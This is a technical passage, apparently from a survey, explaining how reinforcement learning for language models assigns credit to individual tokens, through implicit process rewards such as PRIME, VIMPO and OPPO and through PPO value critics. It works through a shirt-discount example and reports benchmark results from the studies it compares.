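where r(y) is the score of the complete response and the average runs over the reference model's continuations. The partial sum is therefore a kind of expected future score. But the identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, because a model's probabilities over all continuations sum to 1. It guarantees that the partial scores are consistent with the model's own score for the whole response, not that they match the true chance of success.

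PRIME, from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, updates the reward model during reinforcement learning:

1. Start the policy, the reward model and the reference model from the same fine-tuned model.
2. Sample four responses per prompt, check the answers, and drop prompts that are too easy or too hard.
3. Compute the implicit reward of every token, with β = 0.05.
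4. Train the reward model on the outcomes, treating σ(Σ rₜ) as the predicted probability of success, where σ here is the logistic function.
5. For each token, add up the implicit rewards from that token to the end, after subtracting a leave-one-out baseline. Add the result to the leave-one-out advantage of the outcome, and update the policy.

Because of the last step, a token's credit includes the implicit rewards of all later tokens as well as its own. Suppose the reward model has learned the true advantages in the shirt problem, (0, 0.20, 0, −0.70, −0.10). Without discounting or the baseline, the sums from each token to the end are (−0.60, −0.60, −0.80, −0.80, −0.10). The correct discount step still receives a penalty, and the harmless connective receives as much blame as the mistake that follows it. If the scores are exact, each sum equals R − Vₜ₋₁, so PRIME removes the noise from earlier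 tokens but keeps noise from later ones.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 240 steps. It averaged 41.0 percent on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks with PRIME, and 36.9 percent with leave-one-out training on outcomes alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40 percent as many steps as the outcome-only training. Adding implicit rewards raised scores by 1.7 points for GRPO and 3.6 points for PPO.

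Cui and colleagues got the best results from a reward model that started from the policy's initial weights and learned only from current responses. A reward model trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples started out accurate, but when they froze it, its accuracy fell as the policy changed.

One comparison suggests that the implicit scores are not accurate values. Cui and colleagues also used the partial sums as a baseline, subtracting them from the outcome as PPO subtracts a critic's predictions. If the scores were exact, this would give the same average gradient as using the implicit rewards with REINFORCE, apart from a factor of two. But the implicit rewards did much better in training, and their benchmark average was 1.2 points higher.

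### Many splits with the same sum

In the shirt problem, the true advantages of the five tokens are (0, 0.20, 0, −0.70, −0.10), which sum to −0.60. A model that gives every token −0.12 has the same total, so a loss that depends only on the total treats it as being as good as a model that gives the true advantages. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between training, which uses the sum, and reinforcement learning, which uses the individual token values.

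The gradient shows the same problem. For PRIME's reward model, one response changes the parameters in the direction

β · (R − σ(r(y))) · Σₜ ∇log π_φ(yₜ | prefix)

Every token has the same coefficient, so the reward model itself is trained with uniform credit. Any useful differences between tokens' log-ratios come from averaging over many responses. The noise on the opening word averages out, while the "40", which appears mostly in failures, becomes less likely.

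Responses that share a prefix limit the possible splits. Suppose another response is identical up to the connective, then writes "30" and answers 33. Its total should be 1 − 0.60 = +0.40. An even split would give each of its tokens +0.08, but the first three tokens cannot score −0.12 in one response and +0.08 in the other, because their prefixes are the same. The full difference of 1.00 between the two totals must therefore come from the last two tokens.

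Two responses are still not enough to determine how much credit their shared tokens should get, but many continuations are enough if the scores at every prefix average to zero under the policy, as true advantages do. After the connective, 80 percent of continuations succeed, so the average total score is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × (−0.60) = 0.20. The later scores average to zero, so the scores of the shared tokens must add up to 0.20. Applying the same argument at every prefix recovers every token's advantage.

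The identification problem therefore comes from limited data. Long responses rarely share more than their first few tokens, so the model has to generalise from similar prefixes. It may learn that a certain format or phrase is common in correct responses and reward that instead of the tokens that made them correct. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) warns that token-level implicit rewards fit the training distribution well but often generalise poorly. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) scores an agent's whole actions instead of single tokens.

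### VIMPO: a value implied by the policy

VIMPO has no separate reward model. It inserts the current policy into the equation for the optimal one and defines each token's *implied advantage* as

Âₜ = β log(π(yₜ | prefix) / π_ref(yₜ | prefix)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

These scores average to zero at every prefix, because the KL divergence is the average log-ratio. If their sum equalled R − V₀ for every possible response, the argument above would make each one a true advantage. VIMPO trains towards this condition, using the group's mean reward R̄ in place of V₀:

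value loss = ½ · [ Σₜ Âₜ − (R − R̄) ]²

Each training step samples eight responses per prompt, computes the implied advantages and the value loss, standardises the implied advantages across the batch, and uses them in a PPO-style update. The total loss is the value loss plus a small multiple of the PPO loss. The reward appears only in the value loss.

The derivation describes the optimum, but the gradients show what the method does on the way there. The algorithm treats the KL term as a constant, so the value loss moves the policy in the direction

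β · (R − R̄ − Σₜ Âₜ) · Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | prefix)

At the start, every implied advantage is 0, so credit is uniform across tokens, as in GRPO but without the division by σ. Credit stays nearly uniform for a long time because the experiments use β = 0.0005. If the log-ratios minus their KL terms add up to 20 nats, the implied advantages sum to only 0.01. Matching a target of +0.40 would require a total of 800 nats.

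The PPO part gives different tokens different credit, but its average gradient at a prefix, before clipping and rescaling, is β times the gradient of the KL divergence. On average, then, the PPO part pushes the policy further from the reference model in the direction training has already moved it. This speeds up learning if earlier updates were right on average, but it also amplifies any accidental change to the probability of a harmless word until the value loss corrects it. In an ablation, adding the PPO part made training accuracy rise much faster and also moved the policy much further from the reference model.

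The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base. The noisy runs lasted 200 steps, and each reward had a 25 percent chance of being flipped.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| VIMPO | 81.6 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| GRPO, noisy rewards | 75.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| VIMPO, noisy rewards | 78.2 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 35.9 |

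VIMPO led on every benchmark, but each result comes from one training seed. Kang and colleagues tuned VIMPO's two coefficients but used the same learning rate for VIMPO and GRPO. Because VIMPO's PPO part amplifies changes already under way, running GRPO with a higher learning rate would help show whether larger updates explain VIMPO's lead.

### Training on every prefix

The Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model of Gao and colleagues, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, keeps the log-ratio but changes what it has to predict. It averages the token scores up to each position,

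v̄ₜ = (1/t) · (r₁ + … + rₜ)

and trains every one of these averages to predict the final outcome. A prefix from a failed response gets the label 0 even if all its steps are correct. This is not a mistake, because the same or similar prefixes also occur in successful responses. Of the shirt responses that contain the correct discount step, 80 percent get the label 1, so the best prediction after that step is 0.80. A loss on the complete sum gives the model no such target in the middle of a response.

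This interpretation is exact only if the training responses are an unfiltered sample. Gao and colleagues train on one correct and one incorrect response per prompt, and they add a margin that pushes the scores of successes and failures apart. The resulting scores rank prefixes but are not calibrated probabilities.

The reward model identified errors better than earlier implicit models. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the wrong step in a solution, the version based on Qwen3-0.6B had an F1 score of 39.1, compared with 25.4 for the model trained on the sum. Across four base models, the gain ranged from 3.4 to 13.7 points.

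Prefix scores are harder to turn into token credit. Gao and colleagues credit each token with the change in the running total, which is rₜ, but their loss trains the running average. If the average after a mistake is −1 and the next token changes nothing, that token must also score −1 to keep the average at −1. Comparing possible next tokens avoids this problem because they all start from the same total.

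The second part of the method, DistRL, makes such comparisons. Since the reward model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, DistRL can score likely tokens that the policy did not choose and update their probabilities too. In the shirt problem, it could directly raise the probability of "30" even though the policy wrote "40", without generating another continuation. During this stage, the reference model is the policy that generated the current batch.

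The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | GRPO | PRIME | GRPO with prefix scores | DistRL with prefix scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

Prefix training helped most on the Qwen models, and updating the unchosen tokens added between 0.1 and 1.4 points. PRIME scored less than a point above GRPO on the Qwen models and slightly below it on the Llama models, so its original 4.1-point gain did not carry over to this setting.

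Gao and colleagues also compared the token scores with actual continuations. They took 2,500 candidate next tokens on MATH-500 problems and completed the response once from each. The prefix score predicted success moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The change in score from adding one token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcome, about one standard error from zero. Because a single outcome is very noisy, even perfect scores would reach a correlation of only about 0.1 if the true advantages had a standard deviation of 0.05. Still, the test provides no evidence that the scores measure the effect of individual tokens.

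When Gao and colleagues kept updating a reward model on new responses during online training, its accuracy collapsed towards chance, because easy prompts produce almost only successes and hard prompts almost only failures. They prevented this by giving more weight to the rarer outcome for each prompt and by adding the log-odds of the prompt's success rate to every prediction, so that the token scores need to capture only departures from that rate. These changes raised the final average on Qwen3-0.6B from 15.4 to 16.7.

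### Accumulating evidence of success

Bayes' rule gives the log-ratio a meaning for any policy, not just an optimal one. It states that

log-odds after the token = log-odds before + log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ]

where both probabilities are for the policy's next token at that prefix, given how the response eventually turns out. In the shirt problem, the policy writes the correct discount step 70 percent of the time. Among responses that succeed, the share is 0.7 × 0.80/0.60, or 93 percent. Among responses that fail, it is 0.7 × 0.20/0.40, or 35 percent. The token is 2.67 times as likely in successes, and the logarithm of 2.67 is 0.98. This is exactly the gain in log-odds when the value rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

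Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, use this rule to track the value along a response without a critic or extra continuations:

1. Estimate the starting value from the group's success rate, with slight smoothing, and convert it to log-odds.
2. Compute the log-probability of each token twice, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. The difference, limited to ±3, is the token's evidence.
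3. Add up the evidence and convert the running log-odds back into a value after each token. The change in value is the token's raw credit.
4. Give every raw credit the sign of the response's GRPO advantage, then standardise the credits across the group.

The conversion in step 3 depends on the position in the response. For small changes, the credit is about V(1 − V) times the evidence, so the same evidence produces less credit once success or failure is nearly certain.

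Step 2 approximates both probabilities in Bayes' rule, using the model that sees the answer for successful responses and the ordinary model for failed ones. But the ordinary model's responses include successes, which causes an error even if the other approximation is perfect. The evidence for the discount step would then be log(0.80/0.60) = 0.29 instead of 0.98, and its raw credit would be +0.07 instead of +0.20. A successful response would end with an estimated value of 1/(2 − V₀), or 0.71, instead of 1. The method therefore gives successes too little raw credit unless the task is already easy.

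Step 4 removes the sign that the evidence provided, so the discount step in the failed response starts with a penalty, as it would under token weights. Standardising also subtracts the group's average credit. When that average is negative, a token with almost no penalty can end up with a small reward.

Fixing the sign was nevertheless essential in the experiments. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 49.5 percent with the full method and 46.4 with GRPO. Without step 4, it scored 43.0, and the training reward began to fall after about 150 steps. With the evidence but without tracking the value, it scored 46.8. On MATH-500, the full method beat GRPO by 0.7 points for responses of up to 256 tokens and by 10.8 points for those over 1,024. When a 32-billion-parameter model computed the evidence, the AIME score rose to 51.3, but that version also brings in knowledge from a stronger model.

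### When seeing the answer misleads

*On-policy self-distillation* uses the evidence from step 2 directly as a reward for each token. The policy writes a response, then acts as its own teacher by scoring the same tokens with the correct answer or a reference solution in view:

token reward = log π(yₜ | prefix, answer) − log π(yₜ | prefix)

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Can We Trust the Teacher?* that if the teacher were exactly the policy restricted to its successful responses, this reward would be log(Vₜ/Vₜ₋₁) by Bayes' rule. The table compares this with the advantage and the full change in log-odds.

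| Token | Advantage | Ideal teacher's reward | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct discount step | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.98 |
| "40" instead of "30" | −0.70 | −2.08 | −3.58 |
| Wrong total, "34" | −0.10 | −∞ | −∞ |

The ideal reward always has the correct sign, even in the recovered error, where it would penalise the "40" although the response succeeds. However, its size is an unreliable measure of the advantage. A token that raises the value from 0.01 to 0.02 has an advantage of 0.01 but receives a reward of 0.69, more than twice the reward for the discount step.

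A real teacher can also get the sign wrong, because a model that is given the answer differs from a policy that happened to succeed. Suppose the reference solution to the shirt problem adds the tax first, reaching 44, and then takes off 25 percent. A teacher that sees this solution may assign a higher probability to adding the tax at the point where the policy applies the discount, and so penalise a correct step. A teacher that sees only the number 33 may favour any text that leads quickly to "33", whether or not the policy could justify it. The wording of the teacher's prompt can also change the scores.

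For the habitual error, hindsight provides information that outcomes cannot. When given the answer 33, the model may assign "40" a lower probability, and self-distillation can then push the policy towards "30". OPPO cannot use this information, because the GRPO advantage and the credit after step 4 are both 0 when every response fails.

*Can We Trust the Teacher?* proposes taking the sign from a different measurement. At the end of each reasoning step, the method appends a fixed request for the final answer and computes

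margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(all competing answers)

A step gets positive credit if the margin clearly rises during it and negative credit if the margin clearly falls. When the change is small, the method uses the sign of the whole response's advantage. The size of the credit depends on how much new information the step adds to the model's hidden states, and the teacher is used only to divide that credit among the step's tokens. The method can therefore reward the discount step in a failed response. But the margin measures which answer the model would give immediately, so a useful early step may not change it until the model has reasoned further.

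The method scored highest overall in a comparison with GRPO and three forms of self-distillation, and it raised Qwen3-4B's mathematics score by 8.45 points over the untrained model. It corrected the direction of credit for 6 percent of tokens. Like OPPO, it gives every token zero credit when all the responses in a group fail.

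## Training a value head

The log-ratio methods infer a token's value from the difference between two models' probabilities. A critic predicts the value directly, but the PPO critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested hardly distinguished good next steps from bad ones. Since 2025, researchers have identified several causes of poor critics and proposed fixes.

### The procedure

The usual critic is a second copy of the language model with a *value head*, a single row of weights that replaces the output layer. The value head turns the hidden state at each position into one number instead of a score for every vocabulary token, so one forward pass gives a prediction for every prefix of a response. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained such a critic as large as its policy, a 122-billion-parameter agent that works in a Linux terminal.

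Training takes six steps:

1. Copy the policy and replace the output layer with a value head.
2. Warm up the critic. Freeze the policy, sample and score responses, and train the critic to predict the rewards. Most recent recipes spend 15 to 100 steps on this.
3. Sample a batch of responses from the policy, score them, and store the critic's prediction for every prefix.
4. Compute each token's advantage from the stored predictions and the reward, using the formula below.
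5. Update the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the reward, averaged over all positions.
6. Update the policy with the advantages, then return to step 3.

Step 5 gives every prefix of a failed response the target 0, but these targets are right on average, as in the prefix training of Gao and colleagues.

Step 6 uses PPO's clipped objective. With ρ for a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and Â for its estimated advantage, PPO maximises the average of

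min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

where ε is usually 0.2. If the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability by more than 20 percent brings no further gain, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. The critic usually has a higher learning rate than the policy, by a factor of 2 to 15 in the studies below, because it has to keep up with a changing policy.

### What λ controls

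Write vₜ for the critic's prediction after t tokens, and set the final one equal to the reward R, since nothing remains to predict. The change across a token is its *temporal-difference error*:

δₜ = vₜ − vₜ₋₁

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds the errors of later tokens with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

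λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the change in prediction at the token itself remains. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − vₜ₋₁. The table applies both settings to the failed shirt response, first with exact values and then with an invented flat critic. The critic's predictions before the five tokens are 0.50, 0.50, 0.48, 0.45 and 0.40.

| Token | Exact values, λ = 1 | Exact values, λ = 0 | Flat critic, λ = 1 | Flat critic, λ = 0 |
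|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word | −0.60 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Correct discount step | −0.60 | +0.20 | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| Connective | −0.80 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.03 |
| "40" instead of "30" | −0.80 | −0.70 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Wrong total, "34" | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

With exact values, λ = 0 recovers the true advantages. At λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, and the correct discount step still receives a penalty. In the recovered error, where the reward is 1, the "40" would receive 1 − 0.80 = +0.20, so the mistake would earn positive credit even with a perfect critic. Such errors average out over many responses, as they do under uniform credit, but a perfect critic removes little of the noise at λ = 1. At the harmless connective, the root-mean-square credit is 0.45 under uniform credit, 0.40 at λ = 1 and zero at λ = 0.

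The differences between credits at λ = 1 still contain the right information. *TPPO* points out that the gap between two neighbouring tokens' advantages equals the predicted change in value. The "40" receives −0.80 and the "34" receives −0.10, so the effect of the "40" is the difference, −0.70.

With the flat critic, λ = 0 assigns −0.40 to the last token and only −0.05 to the error, and more responses would not correct this. If the flat critic predicts 0.50 after "30", then at λ = 0 "30" beats "40" by 0.10 every time, although the true gap is 0.875. At λ = 1, the gap averages 0.875 whatever the critic predicts, because both tokens share the same earlier prediction, which cancels, so the gap depends only on the rewards. Lowering λ therefore removes noise from later tokens but adds bias from the critic's errors.

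Between the extremes, λ sets how far ahead the estimate reaches. The weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), so the reach is about 20 tokens at λ = 0.95 and about 100 at λ = 0.99. If the "40" comes 30 tokens after the discount step and the "34" comes ten tokens after the "40", then with exact values the discount step receives +0.04 at λ = 0.95 and −0.38 at λ = 0.99.

### A critic that starts as a reward model

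In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that when they used ordinary PPO on long reasoning, responses shortened sharply as soon as training began, and accuracy on AIME problems fell too. They traced the collapse to the common shortcut of starting the critic from a trained reward model instead of warming it up.

A reward model learns to score a response only at its final token, and it tends to give unfinished text low scores. A critic initialised from it predicts values that rise along the response, however good the reasoning is, so most temporal-difference errors are positive. Early tokens had the most inflated advantages, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy comes to favour them and so writes less. A more specific mechanism is also plausible. If the critic assigns higher values to text that looks more complete, then at λ below 1 any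 token that brings the response closer to an ending gets a higher advantage.

Their remedy is the warm-up in step 2, which they call value pretraining. With it, response length no longer collapsed. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, as its predictions reached the right range, and then slowly. They interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens help. Too much pretraining seemed to hurt. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 percent with 100 and 25.1 percent with 150.

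### Rewards that fade with distance

Many implementations train the critic on the target Âₜ + vₜ₋₁, the advantage plus the critic's old prediction, instead of on R itself. For λ below 1, this target is a weighted average of the reward and the critic's own later predictions. At λ = 0.95, the reward's weight 100 tokens before the end is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, and the critic's predictions make up the other 99.4 percent. The critic therefore learns almost nothing about early prefixes from outcomes.

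Yuan and colleagues therefore use two values of λ, a change they call decoupled GAE. The critic gets λ = 1, which makes its target exactly R, and the policy keeps a smaller λ to limit noise. Together with value pretraining, this forms their method, VC-PPO. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with contexts of about 8,000 tokens. On AIME, PPO scored 5.6 percent, GRPO 35.8 and VC-PPO 41.9. Varying only the policy's λ gave the following scores:

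| Policy's λ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy, percent | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |

The run labelled as lacking decoupled GAE also scored 29.4, and it matches the λ = 1 run on a second benchmark. It probably used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. If so, it shows how much noisy advantages hurt the policy, not the effect of fading rewards in the critic's targets.

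An inaccurate critic can bias the policy gradient unless λ = 1, although Yuan and colleagues also argue that no critic adds bias. Their derivation can drop the prediction made before the token because it is a valid baseline. But for smaller λ, the formula still contains predictions made after the token, which depend on the token the policy chose. The flat critic's gap of 0.10 between "30" and "40" is an example of the resulting bias.

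The same fading affects the policy's advantages. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, observe that a fixed λ of 0.95 cuts almost every token of a long response off from the reward. They let λ depend on the response's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With their setting of α = 0.05, λ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so the formula always looks ahead by about 5 percent of the response. On AIME 2024, the full method scored 60 percent with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing one component at a time produced these scores:

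| Version | AIME 2024, percent |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Fixed λ for the policy | 45 |
| Same λ for policy and critic | 33 |
| No value pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

DAPO, which has no critic, scored 50 on the same base model, ten points below VAPO. But VAPO also includes changes unrelated to the critic, such as extra imitation of correct responses. Removing that imitation lowered VAPO's score by 6 points, so the ten-point gap can't be attributed to the critic alone.

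Even with length adaptation, the reward has little direct effect on the advantages of early tokens when α is small. Its weight in the first token's advantage is about e^(−1/α), whatever the length of the response. VAPO uses α = 0.05, which makes this weight about two billionths. Credit for early tokens therefore still comes almost entirely from the difference between the critic's current prediction and an average of its predictions over roughly the next 5 percent of the response. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses α = 0.4, which gives the reward a weight of about 8 percent at the first token.

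### Explained variance

Researchers usually monitor a critic through its *explained variance*:

EV = 1 − Var(target − prediction) / Var(target)

A score of 1 means the predictions match the target, apart from a possible constant error. A constant prediction scores 0, and a negative score means the critic predicts worse than a constant would.

Explained variance depends on the target it is measured against. Suppose half of all responses succeed, and a critic's predictions vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 but are unrelated to success. From one token to the next, they change by only about 0.01. With λ = 0, each target is simply the critic's next prediction, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.01²/0.3², or 0.999. Against the actual rewards, it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09)/0.25, or −0.36. The first figure is high only because consecutive predictions are close to each other. In practice, Qi and colleagues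 saw explained variance climb rapidly towards 1 with targets bootstrapped at λ = 0.99, while training remained unstable.

Measuring explained variance against actual rewards avoids this problem, but the result still needs careful interpretation. Even exact values do not reach 1, because the rest of the response remains uncertain. Among shirt responses that have reached the connective, exact values explain none of the variance just before the choice between "40" and "30", and 77 percent just after it. A critic can also score well while being useless for token-level credit. If half the prompts have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, a critic that predicts the correct rate for each prompt and keeps that prediction throughout the response explains 64 percent of the variance. At λ = 0, it would give zero credit to every token except the last.

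Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use the sign of explained variance to decide when a critic is worth using. At λ = 1, either baseline leaves the randomness of the rest of the response in the advantage. The critic adds the variance of its own errors, P_A. A constant baseline adds the variance of the true values, P_B, because it ignores differences between prefixes. If N is the variance due to the remaining randomness, then

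EV = (P_B − P_A) / (P_B + N)

so explained variance is positive exactly when the critic adds less noise than the constant. EVPO computes it among responses to the same prompt, which also removes differences in difficulty between prompts. If the result is positive, the method uses the critic; otherwise, it uses the group's mean reward.

On the puzzle game Sokoban, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps. When Pan and colleagues added noise to a trained critic in another grid game, FrozenLake, performance fell steadily as the noise increased. EVPO reached a 60.4 percent success rate on Sokoban, compared with 31.4 percent for PPO and 15.6 percent for GRPO. On mathematics, it scored 41.6 percent, compared with 37.3 percent for PPO and 37.9 percent for GRPO. Pan and colleagues prove that the switch never has more variance than the better of the two baselines, but the proof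 applies to exact variances, and an estimate of explained variance from a small group can have the wrong sign.

Higher explained variance does not ensure a better policy. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, explained variance started at −33.6 for a critic without a warm-up and was still negative at half of the logged steps. For a warmed-up critic, it stayed between 0.71 and 0.86 after settling, although that run also had a different reward and different tasks. In smaller runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, a higher critic learning rate made explained variance positive by step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward did not improve. Yang and colleagues concluded that the reward was the bottleneck. Their hardest tasks almost always returned 0, so even an accurate critic had little to distinguish.

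### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a critic's predictions with Monte Carlo values at 19 intermediate positions in each of 64 responses, estimating each value from 128 to 256 continuations. The Monte Carlo values often changed sharply from one position to the next while the critic's predictions hardly moved, a failure they call *value flattening*.

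*TPPO* gives an example in which a false claim that x = 0 was an equation's only solution lowered the chance of success by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04. During training, the critic's accuracy at predicting the direction of value changes fell from 50.3 to 45.9 percent. Random guessing would score about 50 percent.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first starts from the loss. With v̄ for the average prediction over a response,

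average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within the response. For the failed shirt response, the exact values have a loss of 0.402, of which 0.066 comes from variation. The flat critic has a lower loss of 0.219, of which 0.001 comes from variation.

However, this comparison uses only one failed response. Over many responses, flat predictions have a higher average error than accurate ones. After the "40", one continuation in ten succeeds, so predicting 0.10 gives an average squared error of 0.09, while predicting 0.40 gives 0.18. The true values still minimize the loss, and the variance term alone cannot explain flattening when the critic sees enough data.

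The second explanation is that, when data is limited, each response pulls the critic towards its own outcome. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so their hidden states and gradients are very similar. Thousands of positions with the same target then push the critic in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues measured this similarity and found that it fell as the distance between positions grew.

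The proposed remedy, SP³O, trains the critic only at 30, 60 and 90 percent of each response, and also at 95 percent for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every position, and the policy update does not change. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model and benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
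| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, other reasoning | 51.95 | 56.44 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, other reasoning | 64.38 | 64.91 | 66.37 |

SP³O had the highest average in every row, but its lead over PPO in mathematics shrank from 8.0 points on the smaller model to 2.0 on the larger. The critic's squared error against Monte Carlo values fell by 36 percent at a point 30 percent of the way through the response, by 11 percent at the 60 percent point, and by 21 percent at the 90 percent point. SP³O trains the critic at these same positions, so the measurements give little evidence of its accuracy on the tokens in between.

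The ablations raise doubts about the explanation. Training at three random positions gave 36.59 percent accuracy on the 4B model, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Three random positions among thousands of tokens are seldom close together, so they should avoid redundant gradients almost as well as fixed ones. The choice of positions therefore seems to matter more than their number. The extra position at 95 percent supports this reading, since it raised accuracy from 44.10 to 45.57 percent and cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.3 to 1.1 percent. But fixed schedules with 16 or 64 positions lost most of the gain, so the number probably matters too.

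*TPPO* changes the critic's output instead. At each position, the model produces a change in log-odds, and the value is the logistic function of the running total:

vₜ = σ(f₀ + f₁ + … + fₜ)

This follows the same Bayesian rule as the evidence in OPPO, but the critic learns the changes from outcomes. Each output affects all later values, so every later prediction helps train that output. Both forms of critic can produce any sequence of values between 0 and 1, so the new form changes only how the critic learns.

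With the policy held fixed, the TPPO critic correctly predicted the direction of 52.7 percent of value changes, compared with 50.7 percent for a standard critic with the same loss. For changes that were clearer relative to sampling noise, the figures were 53.9 and 51.1 percent. Both critics were only slightly better than chance, yet TPPO raised mathematics scores over PPO by 7.0 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 on Qwen3-8B-Base. Better token credit may explain some of the gain, but so could more accurate values overall or steadier training.

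### Bounded outputs and raw advantages

A critic can also destabilise training when its errors are large. Qi and colleagues looked for the causes of instability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly full reward. They started from the default settings of a common training library and changed one component at a time.

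PPO's reward collapsed even at λ = 1, where a critic's errors add noise but no bias. The cause was PPO's clipping rule, which limits the relative change in a token's probability. With ε = 0.2, it lets a common token's probability rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but a rare token's only from 0.001 to 0.0012. Training became stable with DPPO, a variant that limits the absolute change instead. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, so Qi and colleagues could use this setting to test the critic itself.

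Their next change was to bound the critic's output. An ordinary value head can predict 3 or −2 even when every reward is 0 or 1. With z for the head's raw output, they used

v = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · (½ + arctan(z)/π)

which always lies between the lowest and highest possible rewards. The extreme predictions disappeared, and the training reward approached 1. Training the critic on the actual reward instead of a bootstrapped target then made learning faster and steadier, with the policy still at λ = 0.99.

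They also stopped normalising advantages, which many implementations do by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. As a policy nears full reward, its advantages and updates should shrink. But if the advantages' standard deviation falls to 0.01, normalisation multiplies them by 100, which mostly amplifies estimation error. Subtracting the mean can also turn a small positive advantage negative. Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same, but accuracy on AIME 2025 held up better.

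The last change was to the policy's λ. With a fixed λ of 0.99, the policy fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME accuracy declined after an early peak. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The length-adaptive formula gave the best compromise.

On a larger set of 40,300 problems, bounded outputs still improved training reward and AIME accuracy, while raw advantages helped only modestly. The critic in that ablation had access to the reference answer, so the effects might differ for a critic without that access. The complete method, BPCO, also outperformed a strong critic-based baseline on two models with 30 billion parameters. It beat a group-based method on one of them and matched it on the other, using one response per prompt where the group-based method used 16. All methods generated the same total number of responses, but this comparison doesn't count the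 critic's extra computation and memory.

### Unfinished responses and noisy prompts

Training usually cuts off responses that exceed a length limit. A truncated response gets a reward of 0, which is unreliable because the policy may have been about to answer correctly, so many GRPO recipes leave such responses out of the update. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving them out of the critic's training as well changes what PPO optimises.

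Suppose half of all responses hit the length limit and 80 percent of the rest are correct. A critic trained on every response predicts 0.40 for the prompt, so finished responses receive advantages of +0.60 or −0.40. These average +0.40, which encourages the policy to finish. A critic trained only on finished responses predicts 0.80, so the advantages are +0.20 or −0.80. These average zero, which gives the policy no incentive to finish more often. In a coding experiment, removing unfinished responses from both the policy's and the critic's training data raised the reward among finished responses, but the share of unfinished responses approached 100 percent. EasyPPO removes them only from the policy's data.

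The method's second change concerns prompts with noisy rewards. For a value head, the expected squared size of the gradient from one prefix is proportional to

(prediction − true value)² + variance of the reward

As the critic improves, the first term shrinks and the second remains. Prompts with variable rewards then dominate the updates, even when the critic already predicts them well. EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, which it keeps above a minimum so that the weight stays finite. If the standard deviation were known in advance, this weighting would not change the best prediction for each prefix, but EasyPPO estimates it from the same responses that train the critic.

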